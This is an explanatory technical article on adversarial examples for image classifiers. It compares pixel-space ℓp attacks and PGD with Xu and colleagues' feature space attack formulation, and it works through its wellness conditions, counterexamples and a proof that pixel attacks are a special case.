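# Feature Space and Pixel Space Adversarial Attacks: Defining Perturbations Through an Encoder, a Perturbation Function and a Decoder

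## What is an adversarial example, and what does a pixel-space attack assume?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still read it correctly. The input is usually a photograph. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, shows a picture of a robin that an image classifier recognises with 98.23% confidence. Changing each pixel value by at most 4/255, too little for a person to notice, makes the classifier put the bird in a wrong category. Research groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy concurrently demonstrated the effect in 2013, and many attacks and defences have been published since.

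Most of these attacks add a small number to each pixel value. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) calls them pixel-space attacks and compares them with a more general kind, the feature space attack. In a feature space attack, the attacker turns the image into a different list of numbers, changes that list and turns the result back into an image.

### The attacker's problem

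A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. We call this list x, the correct label y and the classifier M. The loss L_M(x, y) measures how badly M does on x. It is small when M gives y a high probability and large when it does not.

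Training adjusts the internal weights of M to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L_M(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here δ is a list of 3,072 changes, one for each number in the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. Without S the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a truck. Only S ensures that the changed image still shows a cat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) therefore say in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that S should capture which images look alike to people, but they use a much simpler set.

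### Measuring the size of a change

That simpler thing is the ℓp ball: all changes δ whose ℓp norm is at most some chosen ε. The norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Take an image of only four numbers and the change δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0). The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes and comes to 0.07. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The ℓ∞ norm, which the formula approaches as p grows, is the largest single change, 0.04. (Some papers also use "ℓ0", the count of values that change at all, here 2. It is not strictly a norm.)

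The choice of p determines what kind of change the attacker can make. An ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255, a common setting for CIFAR-10, lets all 3,072 values move by up to 8 brightness steps at once. Changing every value by the full 8 steps gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96. An ℓ1 ball of radius 1 lets one value go from 0 to 1, or many values move very little.

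Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that researchers still default to p = 1, 2 or ∞ without much investigation. They tested values from 1 to 2 on four image datasets and found that values between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between changes that affect few pixels and changes that vary smoothly.

### Projected gradient descent

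The standard tool for the attacker's problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name comes from minimisation, but the attacker uses the method to increase the loss. PGD relies on the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value rises. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one pass. With an ℓ∞ ball, the attack runs as follows.

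1. The attacker starts from a random point in the ball around x.
2. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Every value moves by a fixed step α, upwards where its slope is positive and downwards where it is negative. Only the sign of the slope counts.
4. Any value that now lies more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection onto the ball. (For an ℓ2 ball, the attacker instead shrinks the whole of δ until its length is ε.)
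5. Any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to that limit, because no valid image contains it. This is clipping.

The attacker then repeats everything from the gradient onwards. In one line, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_M(x^{t}, y))\big)\Big)$$

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the scale from 0 to 255, to train their CIFAR-10 classifier. Suppose a value is originally 100, the random start puts it at 103, and its slope stays positive. The steps move it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108, and it stays at 108 for the remaining steps. The ball allows a value that is originally 250 to reach 258, but clipping limits it to 255.

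Clipping never takes the image out of the ball, because the original image is valid and clipping a pixel only moves it closer to its original value. But it can leave part of the allowed perturbation unused. Duhme and colleagues note that a widely used automatic version of PGD has this problem, and that a later variant for the ℓ1 norm fixes it by including the pixel limits in the search.

The older fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

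PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different peaks of nearly the same height. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better. This finding is about ℓ∞ balls and does not carry over to every set of changes. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) let the attacker rotate and shift the picture. Gradient steps often got stuck, and trying a grid of angles and shifts was far more damaging.

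### Why tiny changes add up

It is not obvious that moving each value by 8 parts in 255 should matter at all. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and decides by the total score. Adding δ to the image changes the score by w·δ. If the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the products are positive and nothing cancels:

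$$w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 0.96. Each input contributes only about 0.0003 of that. If the classifier answers "cat" for any score above zero, an image with a comfortable score of 0.5 drops to −0.46.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Its signs match those of the weights about half the time, so most of the contributions cancel. If the weights are all equal in size, noise typically moves the output by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less than the attack does. A classifier that is robust to noise can therefore still fail under attack. The gap widens with resolution, because the attack's effect grows in proportion to n, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of n.

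The arithmetic holds for a real classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of attacked ones. Their ε of 0.25 is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after the attack.

It is much less clear whether the same reasoning accounts for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave linearly enough for it to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly, using the fact that many networks are exactly linear within separate regions of their input space. Ordinary images and their attacked versions lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the direction of the attack than along a random one. The sum above is sound for linear classifiers and gives a reason to expect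 adversarial examples in deep networks, but it probably isn't the full mechanism there.

### Access to the model, and training against attacks

PGD needs the gradient, which in practice requires the model's weights. An attack with that access is called a white-box attack. Without the weights, an attacker can compute an adversarial example on another model and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. This works surprisingly often because different networks tend to fail on the same altered images.

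The best-known defence is adversarial training: the developer attacks the model throughout its training and trains it on the attacked images with their correct labels. Formally, training now minimises the loss that the attacker maximises,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L_M(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the weights of M and the average runs over the training data. A model with this training is called hardened. The hardened CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues shows how much the attacker's access matters:

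| Images given to the hardened classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 7-step PGD transferred from a second hardened copy | 64.2% |
| 7-step PGD transferred from a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or 100% minus its accuracy on those inputs. It is 50.0% for seven white-box steps and 35.8% for the transfer from a hardened copy. These results are from 2017 and do not show how well the best defences work now. A low value of the formula still means only that no change in S does much harm, and does not rule out harm from changes outside S.

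### What the ℓp ball takes for granted

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, write S(x) for the perturbation set of an image x, meaning everything that counts as equivalent to x and that an attacker may therefore substitute for it. It therefore matters whether S(x) is the right set. The set can vary from one image to the next, but the ℓp model always uses the same ball, centred on x. The same noise can be easier to see in a photograph of clear sky than in one of gravel. *GreedyFool* (2020) compares patches of noise of equal strength in different parts of a picture, and they are easy to see in smooth parts but hard to see in textured ones.

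The model also assumes that the attacker adds a separate change δ_i to each value. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) point out in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* that these changes can vary independently, so ε has to be small. With a larger ε, the attacker could make the picture unrecognizable with noise. A change that applies the same rule to every value can be much larger before anyone minds. For example, darkening a photograph by 10% turns a value of 0.8 into 0.72. This change of about 20/255 is two and a half times the usual limit, but it leaves every edge and shadow in place.

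This already weakens the most important assumption, that changes with a small norm are invisible and changes with a large norm are visible. Shifting a picture weakens it further, because the norm then compares each pixel with its neighbour's old value. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two slightly rotated or shifted 32 × 32 photographs, a dog and a horse, that look much like the originals. The ℓ∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, and the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, about nine times the largest ℓ2 distance possible within the 8/255 ball. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, scaled, rotated and shifted the entire CIFAR-10 test set, and none of the resulting images fell within the usual ℓp limits. Such changes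 are harmless to a human viewer but can fool a classifier. With shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30°, Engstrom and colleagues cut a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 3%.

The assumption also fails in the other direction, because a perturbation can stay within the norm bound and still make a picture hard for people to recognize. Sharif and colleagues built noise that stayed within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 but was designed to make the picture look as unlike the original as possible, and people's accuracy at naming the picture fell from 91% to 36%. This limit is about three times the common setting of 8/255, so the experiment does not show that the common setting is too loose, and they acknowledge that a lower threshold might be safe.

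An adversarially trained model is not trained on harmless changes that the ball leaves out. If the ball includes changes that alter what the picture shows, adversarial training teaches the model to keep its old answer when the right answer has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies how protecting a model against one kind of error then makes it more prone to the other.

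### Embeddings, encoders and decoders

Pixel values are one way to represent an image as numbers, and an embedding is another. A network computes the embedding, which depends more on patterns such as edges, textures and colours than on the brightness of single points. However, the distance between two embeddings doesn't always match how similar the images look to a person. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that shifting an image by one pixel significantly changed its representation for about 40% of test images, even in leading models of the time.

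An encoder is the function that turns the image into the embedding. The easiest way to get one is to take a trained image classifier and use only its earlier layers. Xu and colleagues use the first few layers of VGG-19, a widely used image network, and treat the output of the last of these layers as the embedding.

A decoder turns an embedding back into an image. VGG-19 classifies images and has no decoder, so Xu and colleagues had to train one. An autoencoder has both an encoder, which usually compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. The two are trained together to make the copy match the original. The copy is rarely perfect, and its difference from the original when the embedding is unchanged is called the reconstruction error. The classifier under attack takes only images as input, so an attacker who changes an embedding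 must decode it and accept this error.

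## How do an encoder, a perturbation function and a decoder define an attack?

Where a pixel-space attacker computes x + δ, Xu and colleagues apply three functions in a row: the encoder f, a perturbation function a that changes the embedding, and the decoder f⁻¹, whose output goes to the classifier M. The attacker looks for the perturbation function that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{a\in A} L_M\big(f^{-1}(a(f(x))),\, y\big)$$

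Here y is still the correct label of the original image. The set A contains the perturbation functions the attacker may use, and it limits the attack just as S limited δ earlier.

| Function | Takes | Returns | Who settles it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | an image (d numbers) | an embedding (e numbers) | the attacker, once, before any attack |
| a | an embedding (e numbers) | another embedding (e numbers) | the attacker, anew for each image, from A |
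| f⁻¹ | an embedding (e numbers) | an image (d numbers) | the attacker, once, before any attack |
| M | an image (d numbers) | a label | the model's developer |

The embedding can be longer or shorter than the image. For CIFAR-10, the VGG-19 layers that Xu and colleagues use turn an image of 3,072 numbers into 128 grids of 16 × 16, or 32,768 numbers. The autoencoder inside the image generator Stable Diffusion produces a shorter embedding. According to *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), it reduces a 256 × 256 photograph from 196,608 numbers to 32 × 32 × 4, or 4,096.

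The encoder need not come from M. For example, Xu and colleagues use their VGG-19 encoder to attack models including a ResNet-50. An attacker who has the weights of M can search A by gradient, backpropagating from the loss through M and then through the decoder to the numbers that specify a. The encoder has to run only once, because f(x) stays the same throughout the search.

For a single image, it makes no difference whether the attacker chooses a function or a list of numbers to add, since only the result a(f(x)) reaches the decoder. The difference shows across many images. "Halve the third number" is one function, but it changes every embedding by a different amount. In Wong and Kolter's terms, the perturbation set is now

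$$S(x) = \{\, f^{-1}(a(f(x))) : a \in A \,\}$$

and its size and shape can change from image to image. The form is now common. Guo and colleagues give the sequence of encoder, optimised perturbation and decoder as the general scheme for attacks in latent space, the embedding space of a generative model.

### A two-pixel example

In this example, an image has two pixels, x = (0.7, 0.3), and a classifier labels an image "cat" when the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.9 is above zero. This image's score is 0.2, so the classifier correctly labels it "cat".

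1. The encoder computes the average of the two pixels and their difference. The embedding is (0.5, 0.4).
2. The attacker may multiply the difference by any factor k from 0.5 to 1.5 and must leave the average alone. A therefore contains one function for each k. The score works out as 0.6k − 0.4, so the attacker takes the smallest factor, 0.5, and the embedding becomes (0.5, 0.2).
3. The decoder adds half the difference to the average for the first pixel and subtracts half for the second. The new image is (0.6, 0.4).

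Its score is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the classifier no longer outputs "cat". The attacker has lowered the picture's contrast by moving each pixel by 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. The same function moves each pixel of (0.9, 0.1) by 0.2 and leaves the flat image (0.5, 0.5) unchanged, so it is not equivalent to adding a fixed δ to every image.

The decoder here undoes the encoder perfectly, which is rare for real networks. Xu and colleagues therefore accept a pair of functions as a feature space attack only if it meets two requirements, which they call wellness conditions.

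### What the embedding has to keep

An encoder that turned every image into the number 7 would fit the formula, but the attacker could do nothing useful with it. The condition on the encoder rules this out. Some classifier g that receives only the embedding must get the label right almost always:

$$\exists\, g:\quad P_{(x,y)}\big[g(f(x)) = y\big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta_1$$

The probability is taken over images and their labels, and δ₁ is the acceptable error rate, which is unrelated to the pixel change δ. Xu and colleagues note that the condition is easy to meet. If the early layers of any good classifier serve as f and its later layers as g, then g(f(x)) is the output of the whole classifier.

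The condition concerns what information the encoder preserves. If a cat and a truck have the same embedding, g must give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. A small δ₁ means that such collisions are rare. The label may still be hard to compute from the embedding, because g can be arbitrarily complex.

The Stable Diffusion encoder shows that an embedding can retain an image's label in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. Zheng and colleagues trained linear classifiers on several kinds of embedding of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 8.0% on the Stable Diffusion embeddings and 84.5% on embeddings from DINOv2-B, a network trained to recognise image content without labels. The Stable Diffusion encoder can still meet the condition despite the low figure, because g need not be linear. It can decode the embedding and pass the image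 to an ordinary classifier. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) in effect tried this by passing 1,000 ImageNet photographs through the Stable Diffusion encoder and decoder without perturbing anything. It measured an average attack success rate of 10.2% on a range of standard classifiers, so the encoder probably meets the condition with δ₁ near 0.1.

### What the decoder has to preserve

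If the decoder loses the attacker's change to the embedding on the way to the image, the attack turns into something else. The condition on the decoder compares the embedding that the attacker asked for with the embedding of the image that comes out:

$$\forall a\in A:\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\big\| f\big(f^{-1}(B^a)\big) - B^a \big\|_2 \;\le\; \delta_2, \qquad B^a = a(f(x))$$

In the two-pixel example, this distance is zero as long as the decoded values lie between 0 and 1. The image (0.9, 0.1) has average 0.5 and difference 0.8. If the attacker raises the difference by half, to 1.2, the decoder computes (1.1, −0.1). This is not a valid image, so clipping changes it to (1, 0), which has a difference of 1.0 when encoded. The decoding error is therefore 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2.

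The value of δ₂ means little by itself because it depends on the scale of the encoder's outputs. If those outputs were all a thousand times smaller, and a and the decoder were adjusted to match, the attack would produce exactly the same images with a δ₂ a thousand times smaller. The error is meaningful only relative to the size of the embedding or, better, the size of the change the attacker makes.

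Trained autoencoders do not meet the condition automatically. *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) studies variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose training also makes random embeddings decode to plausible images. In general, a VAE's encoder does not return a decoded image to the embedding it came from, because ordinary training constrains the encoder only on the training images, and most images the decoder can produce are not among them. Cemgil and colleagues fixed this by adding a training term that pulls the re-encoded embedding towards the one the decoder started from. This is nearly the condition above, but with small random changes instead of the attacker's.

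An autoencoder that reconstructs ordinary images well may still fail to preserve a perturbed embedding. *SelfLift* (2026), a work on faster image generation, measures how much embeddings change when they are decoded and encoded again, using 1,000 samples. Embeddings of real high-resolution images hardly change, while embeddings stretched to high resolution by copying neighbouring values change far more. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) describes an autoencoder that reconstructs images very faithfully but produces visible artefacts when the embedding changes slightly. The suggested reason is that the embeddings of real images fill only a thin part of a high-dimensional space, and training does little to control the decoder in directions that lead out of it. A perturbation function can easily move an embedding in one of those directions.

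Xu and colleagues therefore train their decoder on embeddings they have already changed, and decoding error is one of the quantities they try to reduce.

### Why an unperturbed image need not come back

Xu and colleagues remark that the decoder can always restore an unperturbed image, and that this amounts to including in A the identity function, which changes nothing. The published version, *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2021), repeats the remark unchanged. The remark is wrong as stated, as a very small example shows.

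Let an image consist of two numbers, and let the correct label be "cat" if x₁ is positive and "truck" otherwise. The encoder keeps the first number and drops the second, and the decoder fills the gap with a zero:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1, \qquad f^{-1}(b)=(b,0)$$

The encoder condition holds with δ₁ = 0, because g only has to check whether b is positive. The decoder condition holds with δ₂ = 0 for every perturbation function, including the identity, because decoding any b gives (b, 0) and encoding that gives b again. But with the identity, the encoder maps the image (3, 5) to 3, and the decoder maps 3 to (3, 0).

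The condition concerns decoding an embedding into an image and then encoding that image again. It does not imply that encoding an image and decoding the result restores the image. When the perturbation function in A is the identity, the decoded copy has nearly the same embedding as the original image, on average, but it can differ from the original in whatever the encoder discards.

A further assumption closes the gap. Suppose the encoder never brings two images too close together, so that for some c above zero

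$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 \;\ge\; c\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for all pairs of images. Then an average error of at most δ₂ in the embedding means an average error of at most δ₂/c in the image. If the encoder does nothing at all, as in the pixel attack, c is 1. In the example, (3, 5) and (3, 0) have the same embedding, so no such c exists.

Real encoders resemble the example. *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Provably via Posterior Sampling with Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that the encoder in a latent diffusion model, the family to which Stable Diffusion belongs, maps many images to one embedding. The unperturbed copies that Shaar and colleagues made differ from their originals by about 13 brightness steps out of 255 in a typical pixel, going by the signal-to-noise ratio they report, which already puts them outside the usual 8/255 ball. With Xu and colleagues' decoder, in their test on hardened CIFAR-10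 classifiers, unperturbed copies lie at an ℓ2 distance of 1.85 from the originals, further than any image in the 8/255 ball can be, and attacked images lie at 4.08 for Mądry and colleagues' classifier. In their untargeted attack on ImageNet, where any wrong label counts as success, unperturbed copies lie at 44.67 and attacked images at 54.89.

This matters for counting successes, because neither condition involves M, and M may well use what the encoder drops. Suppose M labels an input "cat" when x₁ + x₂ is above 4. It is right about (3, 5) but wrong about the copy (3, 0), although the attacker has perturbed nothing. A fair test therefore also includes M's accuracy on unperturbed copies, which Xu and colleagues report. The hardened CIFAR-10 classifier gets 77.84% of the originals right and 77.35% of the copies, so hardly any of the attack's success can come from poor copying. For ImageNet,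 accuracy is even slightly higher on copies than on originals.

Running the loop several times separates the two kinds of error. If the decoder condition holds exactly, all the loss happens on the first pass. For example, (3, 5) becomes (3, 0) and then stays there. Any damage on later passes must come from the decoder condition failing or from rounding between passes. *Déjà-VAE* (2026) reports this test on 179 images. For the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 20 steps after five passes and about 84 after twenty-five, when little of the picture can be left. For a modified version of the same autoencoder, the error grows only from about 10 steps to about 11. Both tests rounded the pixels to whole numbers between passes, so rounding alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The unmodified autoencoder seems to fail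 the decoder condition even for the identity function.

An attacker can avoid the restoration problem by attacking only images that the decoder can produce. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (Čermák and Adam, 2021) uses a similar definition, in which the attacker intervenes partway through a decoder. For handwritten digits, Čermák and Adam draw random embeddings, decode them and treat the results as the originals, so nothing is lost. They count it as a drawback that the method can't perturb an arbitrary image. The (3, 5) example has a similar limit, since every image the attacker can submit ends in zero. Unlike an ℓp ball, the set S(x) of a feature space attack might not contain the original image.

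### The attacker chooses after seeing the image

There is a second gap, and it lies in the order of the words "for every a" and "on average". The decoder condition fixes one perturbation function, applies it to all images and averages the error. Then it does the same for the next function. An attacker works the other way round, taking one image at a time and picking a function for that image. Write err(a, x) for the decoding error when function a meets image x. The condition limits the left-hand side below, and an attack can incur anything up to the right-hand side:

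$$\max_{a\in A}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{err}(a,x)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a\in A}\,\mathrm{err}(a,x)\Big]$$

With n equally likely images, the two sides can differ by a factor of up to n. Imagine 100 equally likely images and 100 perturbation functions. Each function has no decoding error on 99 of the images and an error of 10 on the remaining one, which is different for each function. Any fixed function then has an average error of 0.1, so the condition holds with δ₂ = 0.1. But an attacker who chooses for each image the function that fails on it gets an error of 10 on every image, which is 100 times δ₂.

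The attacker has no interest in decoding errors as such. But the search goes wherever the loss of M is high, and a badly decoded picture, with artefacts that M never met in training, is a likely place to find a high loss. Xu and colleagues saw something of the kind when they tried the sign steps of ordinary PGD, which tended to produce a large decoding error. They switched to a gentler optimiser. They also point out that the decoder can still make substantial errors on arbitrary perturbations despite its training, so they penalise the error during the attack itself. With λ for the weight of the penalty, the attacker in practice solves

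$$\max_{a\in A}\; L_M\big(f^{-1}(B^a),y\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\big\|f(f^{-1}(B^a)) - B^a\big\|_2$$

The drawback is that the encoder now has to run at every step to re-encode each candidate image. Unlike the condition, the penalty applies to the actual image and the actual perturbation. But it discourages errors without limiting them, so a large enough gain in the loss will still outweigh the penalty for a bad decoding.

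Xu and colleagues do not report δ₂, but their appendix gives a fair idea of the error. They measure the distance between the embeddings of each new image and the original, after rescaling every channel (one of the grids that make up a VGG embedding) to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their attack changes image style by altering only the mean and standard deviation of each channel. The rescaling cancels those changes, so the remaining distance is decoding error.

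| Hardened classifier under attack | Decoding error, nothing perturbed (ℓ2) | Decoding error under attack (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 36.52 | 41.83 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' training | 25.13 | 43.38 |
| ImageNet, attack towards a chosen label | 193 | 283 |
| ImageNet, attack towards any wrong label | 214 | 236 |

With the penalty in place, the decoding error in every row is larger for the perturbations the attacker picks than for no perturbation, and on CIFAR-10 it is over 70% larger. The figures do not isolate the effect of choosing a function for each image, since some fixed function in A might produce as much error on average. But a test on unperturbed images would understate the error of the attack.

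### What the choice of A decides

Both conditions can hold for an attack that nobody would call an adversarial example. For example, A could ignore its input and always return the embedding of one particular photograph of a truck. The encoder condition does not involve A, so this choice does not affect it. The decoder condition only requires the truck's embedding to decode well. The attack then turns every cat into the same truck, M classifies it as "truck", and the loss is high because y is still "cat".

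So the definition does not guarantee that the new image looks natural or that the old label still applies to it. Both depend on A. Xu and colleagues say this about stealth, which they compare to the stealth of a pixel attack, which depends on the norm. The label is the more serious problem, because if it no longer applies, the attack counts as a success even though M's output is correct.

The encoder condition adds to the difficulty because it requires an embedding from which the label can be recovered, which lets the attacker change the very numbers that determine the label. In the (3, 5) example, the embedding contains only the number that determines the label. The function a(b) = −b turns the 3 into −3, and the decoder returns (−3, 0), which is a truck by the rule of the example. If the embedding kept only the second number, no change to it could alter the label, but it would fail the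 condition unless the second number predicted the first. The perturbation function therefore must not change the part of the embedding that carries the label, and neither condition helps identify that part.

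## Why is the ℓp pixel attack a special case, and what does that prove?

Xu and colleagues call the pixel-space attack a special case of their definition and name the functions that make it one. The encoder and the decoder both return their input unchanged, and each perturbation function adds a list of numbers from the ℓp ball:

$$f(m)=m,\qquad f^{-1}(m)=m,\qquad A=\{\,a_\delta:\; a_\delta(m)=m+\delta,\; \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

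They leave the check to the reader.

### The proof

Since the encoder does nothing, the embedding of an image is the image itself. Substituting the choices into the attacker's problem one at a time gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{a\in A} L_M\big(f^{-1}(a(f(x))),y\big) &= \max_{a\in A} L_M\big(f^{-1}(a(x)),y\big)\\
&= \max_{a\in A} L_M\big(a(x),y\big)\\
&= \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L_M\big(x+\delta,y\big)
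\end{aligned}$$

The last step works because A has exactly one function for each δ in the ball, and the result is the pixel attacker's problem.

These functions must also meet the wellness conditions. For the encoder condition, we can take g = M, so that g(f(x)) = M(x) and δ₁ is the error rate of M on ordinary images. If M is a poor classifier, any better one can replace it, because the condition only requires that some good g exists. For the decoder condition, decoding an embedding B and encoding the result returns B, so the decoding error is zero for every image and every perturbation function, even one that the attacker picks after seeing the image.

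So the attacker can choose from the same images with the same losses in both problems, and the maxima are equal. But the proof concerns the general definition, not any particular attack that fits it. An attacker who uses VGG-19 as the encoder and changes only style cannot produce most of the images in the ℓp ball. On CIFAR-10, the style attack adjusts a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 channels, or 256 numbers in total, while a pixel attack adjusts 3,072. A classifier could therefore withstand every such style attack and still fail on pixel noise.

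Several other general schemes contain the pixel attack in the same way. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) describes natural changes such as snowfall by a function G(x, δ), which gives the pixel attack when G(x, δ) = x + δ. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes a change by a few parameters, such as an angle or a shift in colour, and gets the pixel attack by using one parameter per pixel value. Čermák and Adam perturb the numbers partway through a decoder, and get pixel perturbations if the rest of the decoder returns its input unchanged. Containing the pixel attack is easy, since a scheme only has to let the attacker add an arbitrary small list of numbers.

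### Keeping the pixel values valid

The proof skips the clipping to valid pixel values. The simplest repair is to put it into the perturbation function:

$$a_\delta(m)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(m+\delta)$$

The encoder and decoder still do nothing, so the decoding error stays at zero. The attacker can now reach exactly the valid images in the ball. Clipping cannot move an image out of the ball, and the attacker can reach any valid image x′ inside it by choosing δ = x′ − x, since clipping leaves x′ unchanged.

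If the decoder does the clipping, the attack produces the same images, but whatever the decoder cuts off counts as decoding error, as in the two-pixel example. For an all-white CIFAR-10 image with 8/255 added to every value, the error is 1.74 instead of zero. The decoding error therefore depends partly on how one writes the attack down. This issue may not arise with a trained decoder. Čermák and Adam consider it an advantage that their decoder outputs only valid pixel values.

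### Every attack adds something to the pixels

The claim also has a converse. For any feature space attack, collect the differences between the images it can produce and the original:

$$\Delta(x)=\{\, f^{-1}(a(f(x)))-x \;:\; a\in A \,\}$$

The images the attack can produce from x are exactly those obtained by adding a member of Δ(x) to x. The feature space attack is therefore an additive pixel attack with Δ(x) as its set of allowed changes. This holds for any encoder and decoder, because an image can always be subtracted from another of the same size.

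Both kinds of attack therefore add a change to the pixels, and they differ in the set of changes they allow. Apart from clipping, this set is the same for every image in a pixel attack, but it can vary between images in a feature space attack. Xu and colleagues describe their attack as unbounded in the pixel space, meaning that the attacker sets no limit on the pixel change. The term is slightly loose, because no value in a valid image can move by more than 1.

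Brightness changes show the drawback of a fixed set of perturbations. Multiplying a picture by 1.5 adds 0.05 to a pixel at 0.1 and 0.3 to a pixel at 0.6. An ℓ∞ ball that contains this change needs a radius of at least 0.3, more than nine times the usual 8/255. A ball that large also contains every noise pattern that moves each value up or down by 0.3, and such noise would ruin most pictures. A single ball for all images needs a radius of 1/3, because a pixel at 2/3 goes to 1. In contrast, all the brightness changes of one picture lie along a single line, so one number is enough to specify each change.

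Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining the two sorts of change gives the attacker images that neither offers alone. Let the attacker scale the whole picture by a factor between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂ and then move each value by up to ε₁, with ε₁ smaller than ε₂. Take the two-pixel picture (0.5, 0.8) with ε₁ = 0.03 and ε₂ = 0.1. Darkening by 10% gives (0.45, 0.72), and adding 0.03 to the first pixel gives (0.48, 0.72). The small additive change can't produce this alone, because the second pixel has moved by 0.08. Scaling can't either, because the second pixel requires a factor of 0.9 and the first a factor of 0.96. The argument works for any picture with a pixel brighter than ε₁/ε₂, here 0.3. (They state the theorem for a set of starting images, but the proof handles one image at a time. With every possible image in the starting set, the claim would fail, since the new picture would already be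 there.)

Using a ball with a different radius for each pixel and each image does not solve the problem, although in the brightness example it would allow 0.05 for the dark pixel and 0.3 for the bright one. Mohapatra and colleagues tried both this ball and the single-radius ball with a verifier, a program that proves that no input in a given set changes the classifier's answer. They compared these with a third method, in which they wrote the colour change as extra layers in front of the classifier and ran the verifier on the longer network, whose input was the colour parameter itself. The table gives the average size of change that the verifier could prove harmless for one CIFAR-10 network.

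| Method | Hue (scale 0 to 6) | Saturation (0 to 1) | Lightness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel ball, one radius for all values | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| Pixel ball, separate radius for each value | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Colour parameter as the input | 0.347 | 0.101 | 0.047 |
| The same, with the range split into parts | 0.974 | 0.314 | 0.244 |
| Change at which a grid search found an error | 1.456 | 0.342 | 0.263 |

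Separate radii help a little, but a box of pixel values still lets each value move independently, and the verifier has to rule out all of that noise before it can guarantee anything about lightness. With the parameter as input, the values can only move together, and the guarantee for lightness grows 47-fold even before the splitting. Some of the gain may come from the verifier's approximations, which tend to be looser when more inputs vary. Still, how a set ties the pixel values together seems to matter far more here than its radius.

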